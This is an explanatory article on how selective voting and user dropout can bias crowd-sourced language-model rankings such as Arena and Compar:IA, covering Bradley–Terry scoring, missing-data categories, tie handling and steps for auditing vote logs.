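# Selective voting and user dropout in crowd-sourced AI model rankings

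## How volunteer votes become a model ranking

A crowd-sourced ranking orders language models by the votes of people who compare their answers. The best known comes from Arena, a website that university researchers opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and that was later called LMArena. Anyone can use the site, and by early 2026 it had collected more than 5.5 million votes on text models, according to *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026), a talk by a member of its staff. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that buyers, investors and the companies that build the models treat the ranking as evidence of quality.

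Visitors decide whether to come, what to ask, and whether to vote after seeing two answers. The ranking therefore records only the verdicts of people who choose to vote, and they may not represent all users. A company that judges its own chatbot by the few customers who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button faces the same problem. Arena is easier to examine first because it publishes its rules and some of its data.

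### One battle

A *battle* is one comparison in which a user sees two models' answers to the same prompt, whether or not the user votes. On Arena, the user types a prompt and the site sends it to two models whose names are hidden. The user can vote at once or keep chatting, and the same two models answer every follow-up until the user votes, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. After the vote, the site reveals both names and draws new models for the next response. Only votes cast before the reveal count toward the official ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

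In the data that LMArena (2025) released, a vote is one of four options: one model wins, the other wins, the two tie, or both are bad. A user who sees a battle but doesn't vote, for example by closing the page, is a *silent user*. The *vote rate* is the share of battles that end in a recorded vote.

Arena turns 10% of its direct chats, in which a user talks to a single model, into battles between two randomly drawn models. These battles, which users don't request, began in March 2026. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena decided to count the votes from them on 12 May 2026. Users may skip, and Arena discards the skips, so every vote from these battles favors one answer over the other. The prompts are longer, harder and more often about coding than in ordinary battles. Arena also found that these voters leaned toward the left-hand answer, and that a model had an advantage if a model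 from the same maker had written the earlier replies in the chat. It now estimates both effects alongside the scores and removes them.

### From votes to scores

Arena converts votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for experiments with paired comparisons. Each model i has one number, b_i, for its strength. The chance that it beats model j depends only on the difference between their two numbers:

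P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_i − b_j)))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. The difference b_i − b_j is the log-odds of a win for i, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A computer searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Because the search covers all pairs at once, two models that were never paired still receive comparable scores through the opponents they share.

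The site first used Elo, the chess rating system, which updates ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. It replaced Elo in December 2023. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, explains that most language models do not change from week to week, so the order of the votes should not matter.

Published scores still use the scale of chess ratings. On that scale, a gap of 400 *rating points* means the higher-rated model has ten-to-one odds of winning, so the conversion multiplies b by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and adds a constant. Only the gaps between scores carry information, and Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil call this kind of rescaling purely cosmetic in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*.

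The leading models on Arena have similar ratings. When Hays and colleagues wrote in March 2026, the first-ranked model had a 58% win rate against the twentieth. The natural logarithm of 58/42 is 0.32, and multiplying it by 174 gives a gap of roughly 56 rating points, an average of about three points for each of the nineteen steps between them. Near an even contest, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about seven rating points. A distortion that adds one percentage point to a model's win rate against every other model could therefore lift it two places.

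To warn readers about close calls, Arena prints a rank spread next to each rank, which it defines as the best and worst place a model could hold given the confidence intervals of all the models. Those intervals measure how much the results could vary by chance if Arena collected another set of votes of the same kind, and they narrow as votes accumulate, regardless of who the voters are.

### Ties and "both are bad"

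Voters often pick no winner. In a public file of 1.8 million Arena votes from August 2024, *Certified Corruption Budgets* counted 35.7% as either ties or "both are bad". In the battles that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined, 18.7% of votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad".

The Bradley–Terry formula does not account for ties, so LMSYS chose to count a tie as half a win and half a loss. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) counted "both are bad" votes the same way. Suppose 100 users choose between two models and split 58 to 42, while another 50 vote for a tie. The stronger model now has the equivalent of 83 wins out of 150, and its lead shrinks from 56 rating points to 37. If those 50 users had held the same opinion of the two answers but closed the page without voting, the lead would have stayed at 56.

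A tie often means that the question was easy, so it is not obvious that it should pull two models' scores together. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four rating systems on three sets of Arena battles. When the systems ignored ties in updating scores, they predicted the next outcome, ties included, more accurately. The average relative improvement was between 0.5% and 3.0%, depending on the system. The paper also used a language model to grade 3,000 prompts. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, whereas the closeness of the two models' ratings hardly mattered.

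Converting a "both are bad" vote loses even more information, because two useless answers and two excellent ones both count as half a win for each model. Gostev reports that among the top 25 models the share of "both are bad" votes fell from 17–20% before reasoning models arrived to about 9% in his latest period, but a ranking of relative strength cannot show that improvement. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) keeps the information by adding an imaginary "bad" model with a score of zero, so that two weak models are more likely to get a "both are bad" vote than two strong ones. This method uses every vote, but a user who was disgusted enough to leave without voting still contributes nothing to it.

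### Where users select themselves

Self-selection begins before anyone sees an answer. In *Chatbot Arena*, which describes the site's early form, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report that daily votes jumped when they added models or updated the ranking. Many early voters probably followed AI news. English accounted for 77% of the conversations in that paper and slightly more than half in the data that LMArena described in 2025. Neither mix necessarily matches the *target population*, the users and prompts that the ranking should describe. A hospital choosing a model for discharge letters has a different target population from a games studio.

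Visitors then choose what to ask. Arena supplies no standard questions, which keeps the prompts fresh and varied but makes the mix depend on who visits. In mid-2025, about a third of prompts met Arena's definition of "hard". Visitors can also choose the two models themselves in Side by Side mode, but those votes don't count toward the official ranking.

The ranking depends on users reading both answers before they vote, but some users have no reason to. Someone who came for working code may find it in the first answer and leave without voting, while someone who came to compare models will read both. Voting also reveals the names of the two models, a small reward that appeals more to curious users than to busy ones. Nothing in the procedure prevents these effects, and their size has to be measured from the logs.

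Some people vote once and others vote many times. The early data held about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. In the 2025 data, around 70% of votes were the first in their session, but one session ran to 118 votes. LMArena counts each vote in a session separately. *Dropout*, or attrition, includes both leaving a battle before voting and not returning for later battles.

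Arena also removes some votes. It reported in July 2025 that limits on very common prompts removed about 10% of votes, and that fewer than 4% came from conversations in which users tried to make a model reveal its identity. Since September 2025 it has also excluded users whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal. These filters improve the quality of the recorded votes but do not account for votes that users never cast.

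### What random assignment protects

Users write their own prompts, but Arena picks the two models at random, so users cannot send a difficult prompt to a favourite model or make one company's models appear more often. Over many battles, models available at the same time therefore face similar users and similar prompts. This is the main strength of the design, because it makes comparing their win rates meaningful.

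Arena does not always select models for battles with equal probability. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, says selection is typically uniform, with adjustments, and the April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, mentioned extra battles for new and leading models. To compensate, Arena gives rarer battles more weight when it fits the scores. In the original method, described by Chiang and colleagues, each vote is weighted by the inverse of the probability that the site would draw that pair. The current policy concludes that "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set, the Arena scores remain unbiased."

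That is right about the sampling of models and too strong as a statement about the scores. The operator knows the probability of drawing a pair, because the operator sets it. Nobody sets the probability that a user then votes. In the mathematics of the 2024 paper the site serves a pair and then observes a response, with no provision for a user who gives none. What the votes reveal directly is

P(user prefers i | site shows i and j, and the user votes)

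whereas a reader of the ranking wants the same probability without the last condition. The two agree if voters and silent users would have given the same verdicts on average.

Random assignment cannot guarantee that the votes represent everyone who saw a model's answers, because users decide whether to vote after seeing them. Suppose a model often refuses harmless requests, and half the users who meet a refusal leave in annoyance. The model was assigned to an ordinary cross-section of users, but many of its harshest critics left without voting, so its score is too high. Giving extra weight to that model's remaining battles would make up for the number of lost votes but would not recover the missing opinions.

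Companies that submit models can also skew the ranking by choosing which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that some companies could test many variants of a model in private and publish only the best score. It counted 27 variants from Meta before the Llama 4 release. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high even if all the variants are equally good. Arena replied that its policy allowed every company to test variants, that the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it faded to zero as fresh votes came in. At the spacing in the example above, 11 points would move a model three or four places, so Arena's defence depends on the fresh votes to correct the score. Since September 2025, Arena has marked such scores as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. More votes don't correct selection by users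 in the same way. If the people who dislike a model's answers keep leaving without voting, more votes from those who stay will make the model's score more precise but leave it biased.

### Three kinds of missing votes

Whether anyone can repair the damage depends on why users don't vote. Statisticians classify the reasons for missing data with a scheme that dates back to Donald Rubin's 1976 paper *Inference and Missing Data*, in which he asked when an analyst may ignore the process that causes the missing data. For an arena, let Y be the verdict a user would give, X the characteristics the site records, such as the prompt's language and topic and the pair of models, and V the event that the user votes.

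Votes are *missing completely at random* if the chance of V depends on neither X nor Y, as when a server fault deletes every tenth vote. This makes the ranking noisier but does not bias it.

Votes are *missing at random* if the chance of V depends on X but, once X is known, not on Y. Despite the name, the missing votes can follow a strong pattern. Suppose half of all battles concern code, and users vote in 10% of those battles but in 20% of the others. Code then supplies a third of the votes instead of half, and models that are good at code rank too low. If, within each topic, users who would favour one model are as likely to vote as users who would favour the other, an analyst who knows the topic of every battle can correct this by reweighting the votes so that code counts for half. This is called *ignorable missingness* because the analyst can ignore why votes are missing after accounting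 for X, although the raw ranking may still be wrong.

Votes are *missing not at random*, also called *non-ignorable missingness*, if the chance of V depends on Y even among users with the same X. For example, two users might ask the same kind of coding question and see the same pair of models. One prefers the short answer, copies it and leaves without voting, while the other prefers the long one, reads to the end and votes for it. If this happens often, long answers win a larger share of the votes within every topic than they would if everyone voted, and restoring the topics to their proper shares does not correct this.

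The recorded votes alone cannot show whether the missing votes are ignorable, because checking would require the missing verdicts. Whether they are ignorable can also depend on what the site records. If it logged which users copied an answer before leaving, and copying fully explained the link between a user's verdict and not voting, the same departures would become ignorable. This classification does not cover people who never visited Arena, because they produced no battle and so have no row in the log from which a verdict could be missing.

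## How missing votes change a ranking

If users who prefer one model vote more readily than users who prefer its opponent, the recorded votes favour that model, and a short calculation gives the size of the error. Take two models, i and j, and leave ties aside for the moment. Let p be the share of users shown this pair who prefer i. Users who prefer i vote with probability r_i, and users who prefer j vote with probability r_j. Out of N battles, the site can expect N × p × r_i votes for i and N × (1 − p) × r_j votes for j. Dividing the votes for i by the votes for j gives the observed odds, and N cancels:

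observed odds = [p / (1 − p)] × (r_i / r_j)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

observed log-odds = true log-odds + ln(r_i / r_j)

The fraction r_i / r_j is the *response ratio*, which measures how much more likely users are to report one verdict, once they have reached it, than the opposite one. When the ratio is 1, its logarithm is zero and the votes match the true odds, whether 80% of users vote or 4%. A low vote rate therefore doesn't by itself indicate bias. If 90% of one model's supporters vote and 60% of the other's do, the response ratio is 1.5, which distorts the result more than the ratio of 1.2 produced by vote rates of 3% and 2.5%.

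### A false lead in 10,000 battles

Suppose a site shows models i and j in 10,000 battles, and users prefer each model in 5,000 of them. Users vote in 44% of the battles where they prefer i and 40% of those where they prefer j. The site therefore records 2,200 votes for i and 2,000 for j, a response ratio of 1.1. The natural logarithm of this ratio is 0.095, which gives model i a false lead of about 17 rating points.

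The standard error of the log-odds is √(1/2,200 + 1/2,000), or 0.031, and the 95% interval for the lead runs from roughly 6 to 27 points. An analyst who saw only the votes would conclude that i is better. The interval does not account for the 5,800 users who didn't vote, and bounds that allow for any verdict from them are far wider. An overall vote rate of 42% is not unusually low. In *Search Arena* (2025), a collection of battles between models that search the web, about half of the roughly 24,000 conversations have a vote.

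The table shows the formula's results for two equally liked models. Its last column gives the number of votes on the pair at which the expected 95% interval no longer includes zero.

| Response ratio | Example vote rates | Recorded win rate | False lead (rating points) | Votes until the lead looks real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 42% and 40% | 51.2% | 8 | 6,500 |
| 1.1 | 44% and 40% | 52.4% | 17 | 1,700 |
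| 1.25 | 50% and 40% | 55.6% | 39 | 310 |
| 2 | 80% and 40% | 66.7% | 120 | 36 |

In March 2026, adjacent models in Arena's top twenty were about three points apart on average. At that spacing, a response ratio of 1.05 would shift a model by almost three places, and a ratio of 1.25 would shift it by about thirteen. A ratio of 2 would shift it by more than the gap between the first model and the twentieth.

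Collecting more votes makes the false lead look more certain. With 100,000 battles and the same habits, the lead is still 17 points, but the interval narrows to between 13 and 20. With a million battles, it runs from 16 to 18. Pollsters call this the big data paradox, a term from Xiao-Li Meng's 2018 work. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) shows that if the response rate stays constant and responding is correlated with the answer, the error, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of the sample size. In the arena example, the false lead is 3.1 standard errors after 10,000 battles and 9.8 after 100,000.

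Another measure of the damage is the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) calculated this for two surveys about COVID-19, using India's CoWIN vaccination records as the truth. The larger survey had a median of 25,000 respondents and was as accurate as a random sample of two people. A smaller, designed survey of about 2,700 was as accurate as a random sample of nine. The loss is milder in the arena example, where 4,200 votes estimate the win rate about as well as 400 votes from randomly chosen users would. At a response ratio of 1.1, even an unlimited supply of votes would do no better than 441 votes from randomly chosen users.

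### From one pair to the whole ranking

A ranking combines many pairs, so the effect on it depends on how the response ratio varies from pair to pair. The simplest possibility is that the vote rate belongs to the winning model: a user who prefers i votes with probability r_i, whichever model it beat. One model might write lively answers that its admirers enjoy rewarding, while another writes code that its admirers copy before they close the page. Putting these rates into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

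observed log-odds = (b_i + ln r_i) − (b_j + ln r_j)

This is another Bradley–Terry model, with each score shifted by ln r_i. Only differences between scores matter, so any vote rate shared by all models cancels out, but differences in vote rate between models can reorder the ranking.

A test of fit cannot expose the distortion, because the distorted model fits the votes perfectly. In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of i over j, j over k and k over i add up to zero. The errors ln(r_i/r_j), ln(r_j/r_k) and ln(r_k/r_i) also add up to zero, so the distorted results are as consistent as the true ones. LMSYS computed its confidence intervals with a "sandwich" method, which remains valid even when the Bradley–Terry formula describes the win rates badly. This does not help here, because the recorded win rates are wrong even though the formula describes them exactly.

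The same thing happens if the vote rate depends on which model loses, as when users leave in annoyance after a refusal. Suppose a model refuses 5% of prompts, everyone who sees a refusal prefers the other answer, and half of those people leave without voting. On the remaining prompts, users prefer each model half the time, and everyone votes. The model's true win rate is 47.5%, which puts it 17 points behind. But out of every 100 comparisons, it gets 47.5 votes and its opponent gets 50, so it appears only 9 points behind. Users who prefer this model are 1.05 times as likely to vote as users who prefer its opponent, so its gain of about 8 points matches the top row of the table.

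Statisticians in other fields encountered this problem long ago. Epidemiologists studying a rare disease often recruit patients at a much higher rate than healthy people, so selection depends on the outcome. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves that a logistic regression still holds in such a sample. Only its intercept changes, by ln(p₁/p₀), where p₁ is the chance of selecting someone with the disease and p₀ the chance of selecting someone without it. The proof uses the same Bayes' rule calculation as the one for votes.

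Epidemiologists can tolerate a wrong intercept because they usually want the slopes, such as how much smoking raises the odds of disease. A ranking's scores, however, are the constants that absorb the error. *The estimation of Generalized Extreme Value models from choice-based samples* (Bierlaire, Bolduc and McFadden, 2006) gives the result for choices among several options, which is closer to an arena. In the standard model of such choices, sampling people by what they chose shifts each option's constant by the logarithm of its sampling rate. Only the sum of the original constant and this logarithm can be estimated from the data. For an arena, the sum is b_i + ln r_i, where b_i is model i's true score and r_i is the rate at which people who prefer it vote. A well-liked model whose admirers seldom vote can therefore have the same record as a less-liked model whose admirers vote often.

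Transport researchers, who often interview travellers at the station or airport they chose, can correct the constants with outside information. The choicer guide *Choice-based sampling and WESML weights* simulates a population in which 15% of people choose one option, then samples equal numbers of people who chose each of four options. A model fitted to this sample without correction predicts a share of 24.6% for that option. Weighting each person by the population share of the option they chose, divided by its sample share, brings the prediction back to 14.9%. This correction requires the population shares, which may come from ticket sales in the case of travel. No arena has an outside count of how many users prefer each model's answers, because that is what the ranking is meant to estimate.

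Some comparisons remain accurate even when voting is selective. *The Directions of Selection Bias* (2016) shows that the odds ratio among selected people equals the true odds ratio multiplied by a term for how the exposure and the outcome interact in their effect on selection. For an arena, the exposure might be the topic and the outcome the verdict. If the response ratio is 1.1 on coding prompts and also 1.1 on all others, model i's lead over j is 17 points too high in both categories, but the difference between the two leads is correct. A reader could then trust a finding that i is relatively stronger at code, but not that it is stronger overall.

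The same reasoning applies to the position of the answers. Some users who like the left-hand answer may leave without reading the other. If the site places models left and right at random, and these users leave equally often whichever model wrote the answer, both models lose the same share of their supporters and the result for the pair stays correct. The result becomes wrong when the chance of leaving depends on which model the user prefers.

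The perfect fit depends on the logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry formula, and the textbook credits Kagan (2001) with proving that no other curve has this property. The main alternative for paired comparisons, Thurstone's 1927 model, uses the normal curve (Cattelan, 2012, *Models for Paired Comparison Data*), so selective voting would leave a small misfit in it. But after rescaling, the two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point, so an operator who switched models to detect selective voting would probably not find it.

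### Random, group-based and verdict-based silence

Missing votes that are unrelated to the verdicts users would have given make a ranking less precise but do not bias it. Cattelan reanalyses a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared six foreign universities in pairs, and 91 of them accidentally overlooked the comparison between Paris and Milan. These missing answers widen the confidence interval for that pair by about 20%. In general, if a fraction v of users vote, intervals are 1/√v times as wide as they would be if everyone voted. They are 1.4 times as wide when half of users vote and 3.2 times as wide when a tenth do. An operator can recover the lost precision by collecting more votes.

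When voting rates differ between groups of users but don't depend on the verdict within each group, the ranking describes the wrong population. In the earlier example, half of all battles concern code, and users vote in 10% of those battles but in 20% of the others. Suppose 60% of users prefer model i on code and 40% prefer it elsewhere. Across all battles the two models are equal. But only a third of the votes come from code battles, so i wins 46.7% of the votes and appears 23 rating points weaker than j. That gap is correct for a population that asks about code a third of the time.

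The bias formula gives the same answer. Overall, 14% of users who prefer i vote and 16% of users who prefer j do, a response ratio of 0.875. The ratio is 1 within code and also 1 within the other topics. An overall ratio other than 1 therefore does not show which kind of missing votes caused it. Whether restoring the groups to their proper shares will remove the error depends on the ratio within each group.

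If users' decisions to vote depend on which model they prefer within every group, changing the mix of groups cannot remove the bias. Suppose that in both topics, users who prefer model i are 1.1 times as likely to vote as those who prefer its opponent. Model i's recorded win rate is then 62.3% on code instead of 60%, and 42.3% elsewhere instead of 40%. Its rating is 17 points too high in each topic, so it is also too high for a population of programmers, novelists or any mixture of the two. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026), which proposes a flexible method for ranking models, assumes that votes are missing at random and warns that its corrections cannot remove the bias if they are not.

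Hatzinger and Dittrich (2011) write this dependence as an equation in *prefmod*, which presents their software for paired comparisons. They set the log-odds of silence to α + βy, where y is 1 if the respondent prefers one object and −1 if the respondent prefers the other. A β of zero means that silence is unrelated to preference. In the 10,000-battle example, the silence rates of 56% and 60% that produce a 17-point lead correspond to a β of only about −0.08.

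People may skip a paired comparison because of the verdict they would have given, but this is not inevitable. *Missing observations in paired comparison data* suggests that missing comparisons are most commonly either completely random or dependent on the unseen verdict. It applied a model that allows for both to a survey about the qualities of a good teacher and found little evidence that missingness depended on the verdict. This is weak reassurance for an arena, because survey respondents have agreed to answer questions, whereas many arena users came for help with a task and may lose interest in comparing the two responses once one is satisfactory.

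### Skipping before the answers appear

A user who decides to skip a battle before either answer appears has no verdict yet. The decision can depend on the user's mood, habits and question, but not on what the models wrote. On Arena it cannot depend on which models they are either, because the platform draws the pair and hides the names until after the vote, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* describes. For a given user with a given prompt,

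P(no skip | pair of models, verdict) = P(no skip)

The response ratio for that kind of user and prompt is therefore 1. Early skips can reduce precision and change the mix of users and prompts, but they cannot make the ranking wrong for the people who remain.

Missing votes can distort a ranking by changing the mix of users who vote. Impatient users, for example, may skip more often and also prefer short answers. Suppose half of all users are impatient but skip so often that they supply only a third of the votes. If they prefer a terse model 60% of the time and the other users prefer it 40% of the time, the model is rated about 23 Elo points too low. An operator can correct this error only with a good measure of impatience. Even without the correction, the ranking accurately describes users who do not skip.

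This protection applies only when users skip before seeing anything from the two models, so it does not cover someone who leaves at the third question of a conversation after reading two earlier pairs of answers. Some platforms offer an early skip button, but people who don't use it can still leave after they read the answers.

### When ties go missing

Users who find two answers equally good have little reason to report it, so ties may go missing more often than wins and losses. Suppose that out of 100 users, 40 prefer model A, 30 prefer model B and 30 see a tie. Counting each tie as half a win for both models gives A 55 wins and B 45, a gap of 35 rating points. If half of the users who see a tie don't vote, A has 47.5 wins and B has 37.5, and the gap grows to 41 points. If none of them vote, it grows to 50. The order of the two models doesn't change, because each tie adds half a win to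 both.

That guarantee covers a single pair. In a larger ranking, models that deserve the same score can receive different ones if votes go missing more often for one than for the other. Suppose D and E both meet a stronger model C, and each wins 30% of those battles, loses 40% and ties 30%. Both should score 35 points below C. If half of D's ties with C go missing but none of E's do, D falls to 41 points below C and 6 points below E. Direct battles between D and E would reduce this gap, but would close it only partly if many of the votes come from battles with C.

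Analysts create similar differences when they decide which votes to use. Like LMSYS, *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) counts a tie as half a win for each model, but it discards "both are bad" votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French government's arena Compar:IA, uses only decisive votes, about 137,000 of them. Suppose 18.7% of votes are ties and 17.0% are "both are bad", the shares that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* reported, and the decisive votes split 58 to 42. Counting ties and "both are bad" votes as half a win for each model gives a gap of 36 points between the two models. Discarding "both are bad" votes gives 43, and using only decisive votes gives 56. Gaps from different rankings are therefore comparable only if the rankings treat ties and "both are bad" votes the same way.

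How ties are scored matters less when they are rare. In the survey of universities, about 11% of answers expressed no preference. Cattelan scored the six universities once by splitting those answers evenly and once with a model that treats them as a separate outcome. Both methods gave the same order and almost the same scores.

Missing ties have different effects in models that treat a tie as a separate outcome. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes two such models, Rao and Kupper's (1967) and Davidson's (1970). In Davidson's model, the odds of a win against a loss depend only on the two scores, and a separate parameter controls how common ties are. If users who see ties vote less often, by the same factor for every pair, only that parameter changes. In the example with A and B, the gap stays at 50 points however many ties go missing. Rao and Kupper's model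 treats a tie as a difference too small for the user to notice, and its estimate of the gap rises from 38 to 42 points when half the ties disappear.

Both rating models assume that two AI models are more likely to tie when their scores are closer. Tang and colleagues found little sign of this on Arena, where ties were only slightly rarer even in the most unequal tenth of battles. They also checked whether ignoring ties had improved the ratings simply because it meant fewer updates. Removing the same number of updates at random brought no improvement, so updating on ties had itself been making the ratings worse.

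Those results cover only ties that users reported, because the study could not observe users who saw no difference and left without voting. They still suggest that missing ties would matter for very easy or objective questions, which produce the most ties. Users who ask these questions often have what they need after reading one response. If they leave without voting, easy questions make up a smaller share of votes than of battles, and the ranking reflects harder questions than people usually ask.

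## Checking the logs for selective voting

Logs don't contain the response ratio because it depends on the unrecorded verdicts of users who didn't vote. An operator can still use the logs to check whether users vote more often after some models' answers than after others', and which kinds of battle are missing from the votes.

### Step 1: log every battle

To calculate a vote rate, a site needs to count all the battles it has shown, including those without a vote. For each battle, the log should hold the prompt and its language, the two models and their positions, the times at which each answer started and finished, and the last thing the user did. The log should also include battles that users abandoned while a model was still writing. The public data from the French arena Compar:IA contain only completed answers (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026, *Worth the Wait?*), so if users give up on slow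 models, those departures are missing.

The operator must also calculate the vote rate per conversation. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026. The ratio of votes to prompts, about 42%, is not a vote rate because a conversation can contain several prompts. The site publishes separate datasets of conversations, final votes and reactions to individual messages, which makes a per-conversation rate possible. Chen and colleagues used a release with 410,016 conversations and 149,209 votes. After they removed non-standard modes and automated traffic, 36% of the remaining conversations had a final vote.

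Even that figure misses some verdicts. In 13% of conversations, visitors gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to at least one message. The site offers a final vote only to people who have not done this, so as many as 49% of conversations may contain some kind of verdict. An audit that counted only final votes would treat many people who had stated a preference as if they had not.

Automated traffic makes users look less willing to vote than they are. Chen and colleagues found 119 visitor identifiers that each started more than 20 conversations in one day. These identifiers accounted for 14,893 conversations, almost none of which received a vote. Keeping those conversations in the data would have lowered the vote rate by about one percentage point. If a script had sent only coding prompts, including its conversations would also have made programmers look unwilling to vote.

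Released data have usually been filtered. Compar:IA withholds any conversation in which its software detects personal data, along with its votes, which removes about 5% of conversations. In *Search Arena*, 53% of the released conversations have a vote, but its operators first removed server errors, inconsistent configurations and other quality problems. They recorded roughly 800 to 1,500 conversations a day for seven weeks, or about 40,000 to 75,000 in total, so these filters may have removed more than a third. The vote rate among all the battles users saw could therefore be quite different from 53%.

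### Step 2: compare vote rates

The operator can now calculate the vote rate (votes divided by battles) for each model and each pair of models, then break it down by answer length, delay, refusal and language. The comparison between models is the most informative because random pairing gives every model similar users. If one model has a lower vote rate, its answers, or the way the site delivered them, affected the decision to vote.

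This reasoning holds only for models that were available at the same time and that the site paired at random. *What Wins a Vote?* reports that users chose the models themselves in 19% of the Compar:IA battles with a decisive vote (one that names a winner). An audit should analyse these battles separately.

Small differences take many battles to detect. To have an 80% chance of telling a 41% vote rate from 40%, at the usual 5% significance level, an operator needs about 38,000 battles in each group. Telling 42% from 40% takes about 9,500, and telling 45% from 40% takes about 1,500. These numbers apply only if the battles are independent. If the same people contribute many of them, the operator needs more battles and should calculate the uncertainty by user instead of by battle. Testing 100 models at the 5% level would also flag about five by chance.

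Even a difference of two percentage points in overall vote rate can matter. In the earlier example, a model gained a false lead of 17 rating points because its admirers voted 44% of the time and its critics 40%. Its overall vote rate was 42%, only two percentage points above that of a model whose admirers and critics all vote 40% of the time.

Comparisons by answer length, delay or refusal are harder to interpret, because the prompt affects both the answer and the user's willingness to vote. A difficult question may produce a slow answer and also come from a patient user. Chen and colleagues studied delay in 324,029 Compar:IA conversations. When the answers took about 2.7 times as long as usual for their length, visitors were 1.3 percentage points more likely to vote. The researchers then looked only at slowdowns caused by congestion, measured by the same model's delays for other visitors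 that day. The estimated effect on voting fell to zero, with a 95% interval of about 1.6 points either way.

They also studied an accidental experiment. To save money, Compar:IA sometimes reused an answer that a model had already given to the same prompt. A random draw decided whether the visitor saw this stored answer, which typically appeared in full within a second, or watched the model write a new one. When the researchers compared battles with the same prompt, each stored answer was associated with a vote rate only 0.3 points lower, which could easily be chance. The difference was 1.7 points before they accounted for the prompt, because some prompts had received more stored answers than others.

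Stored answers did change how people voted. They were 25.8 percentage points less likely to win a decisive vote than new answers to the same prompt. When one of the two answers was stored, the share of votes that were ties also fell, from 36% to about 26%. The overall vote rate would not have shown either change, so an audit should count wins, losses, ties and "both are bad" votes separately.

No arena appears to have published a full comparison of battles that received votes and battles that did not. The closest public evidence is the results on delay and stored answers, which concern how the site delivered answers, not which model wrote them. These results don't show whether users vote less often after, for example, a refusal or a short piece of working code.

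### What equal vote rates can hide

Suppose that 22% of the battles between models i and j end in a vote for i, 20% end in a vote for j, and the rest end without a vote. If we ignore ties, the log gives us two numbers, but there are three unknowns: the share of users who prefer i, the vote rate of those users, and the vote rate of users who prefer j. Many combinations of these three values fit the log equally well.

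| Users who prefer i | Vote rate of those who prefer i | Vote rate of those who prefer j | Response ratio | True lead of i (rating points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55% | 33% | 1.65 | −70 |
| 50% | 44% | 40% | 1.10 | 0 |
| 52% | 42% | 42% | 1.00 | 17 |
| 60% | 37% | 50% | 0.73 | 70 |

The overall vote rate is 42% in every row, and i is always about 17 points ahead in the recorded votes. Collecting more battles would measure the 22% and the 20% more precisely but would not show which row is correct.

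Comparing vote rates across models has the same weakness. In a hypothetical case, a model delights some users and annoys others by refusing their requests. Half of all users prefer it to its opponent, and 44% of them vote. Of the users who prefer the opponent, only 36% vote, because many leave in irritation. The model's overall vote rate is therefore 40%. If other models also have a vote rate of 40%, the comparison won't reveal the selective voting, even though it gives this model a false lead of 35 points.

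Unequal vote rates don't prove that the ranking is biased, either. A model that writes entertaining answers might raise the vote rate to 50% among both its admirers and its critics. The response ratio would still be 1, and the only effect would be more votes from that model's battles. An operator who finds that vote rates differ between models has reason to investigate those models' answers, but the scores could be biased even if the rates were equal.

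### Step 3: compare votes by turn

Users can leave after the first pair of answers or after several more. At each turn, the operator should count how many people vote, how many ask another question and how many leave. The operator can then fit one ranking to votes cast after a single turn and another to later votes, to see whether the order of the models depends on how long people stay.

Checking the logs for selective voting requires a record of what the user had seen when they voted, because a conversation can continue after the vote. *What Wins a Vote?* reconstructed the visible text for 137,293 decisive votes on Compar:IA. In 15,357 cases, or 11.2%, the conversation continued after the vote, and the study excluded everything that came later. Only 15,552 battles had more than one turn when the user voted. Counting turns in the finished conversations could have nearly doubled this multi-turn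 group by adding votes cast after a single turn.

In votes cast after one turn, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its opponent had 30% higher odds of winning, compared with 7% higher odds in votes cast after several turns. If many single-turn voters dropped out, models that use a lot of bold text would therefore probably score lower.

*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) ranked models separately on multi-turn conversations about images, and Anthropic's Claude models did better there than overall. Neither study can show whether people change their minds as they read more or whether the people who stay differ from those who leave. The models also influence who stays. Chen and colleagues estimated that doubling the wait for the first answers lowers the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points, from about 23%.

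Comparing votes by turn covers only the people who eventually voted. Departure counts show when users who never voted left, but not why, since someone may leave after an answer because they found what they needed or because they gave up.

### Step 4: compare topics

The operator should label each battle's topic using only the opening prompt, because the answers influence what users ask next. It should then compare the mix of topics in voted and silent battles, drawing both groups from the same weeks because the pool of voters changes over time.

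Chou and colleagues made a similar comparison between battles and direct chats with one model on the Chatbot Arena site. They used a language model to sort conversations about images into categories. Direct chats contained more coding, homework and diagrams, while battles contained more captioning, humour and creative writing. The researchers suspected that people used direct chats to get free help from commercial models with everyday tasks. The same method would work for comparing battles with and without votes, which this study did not do.

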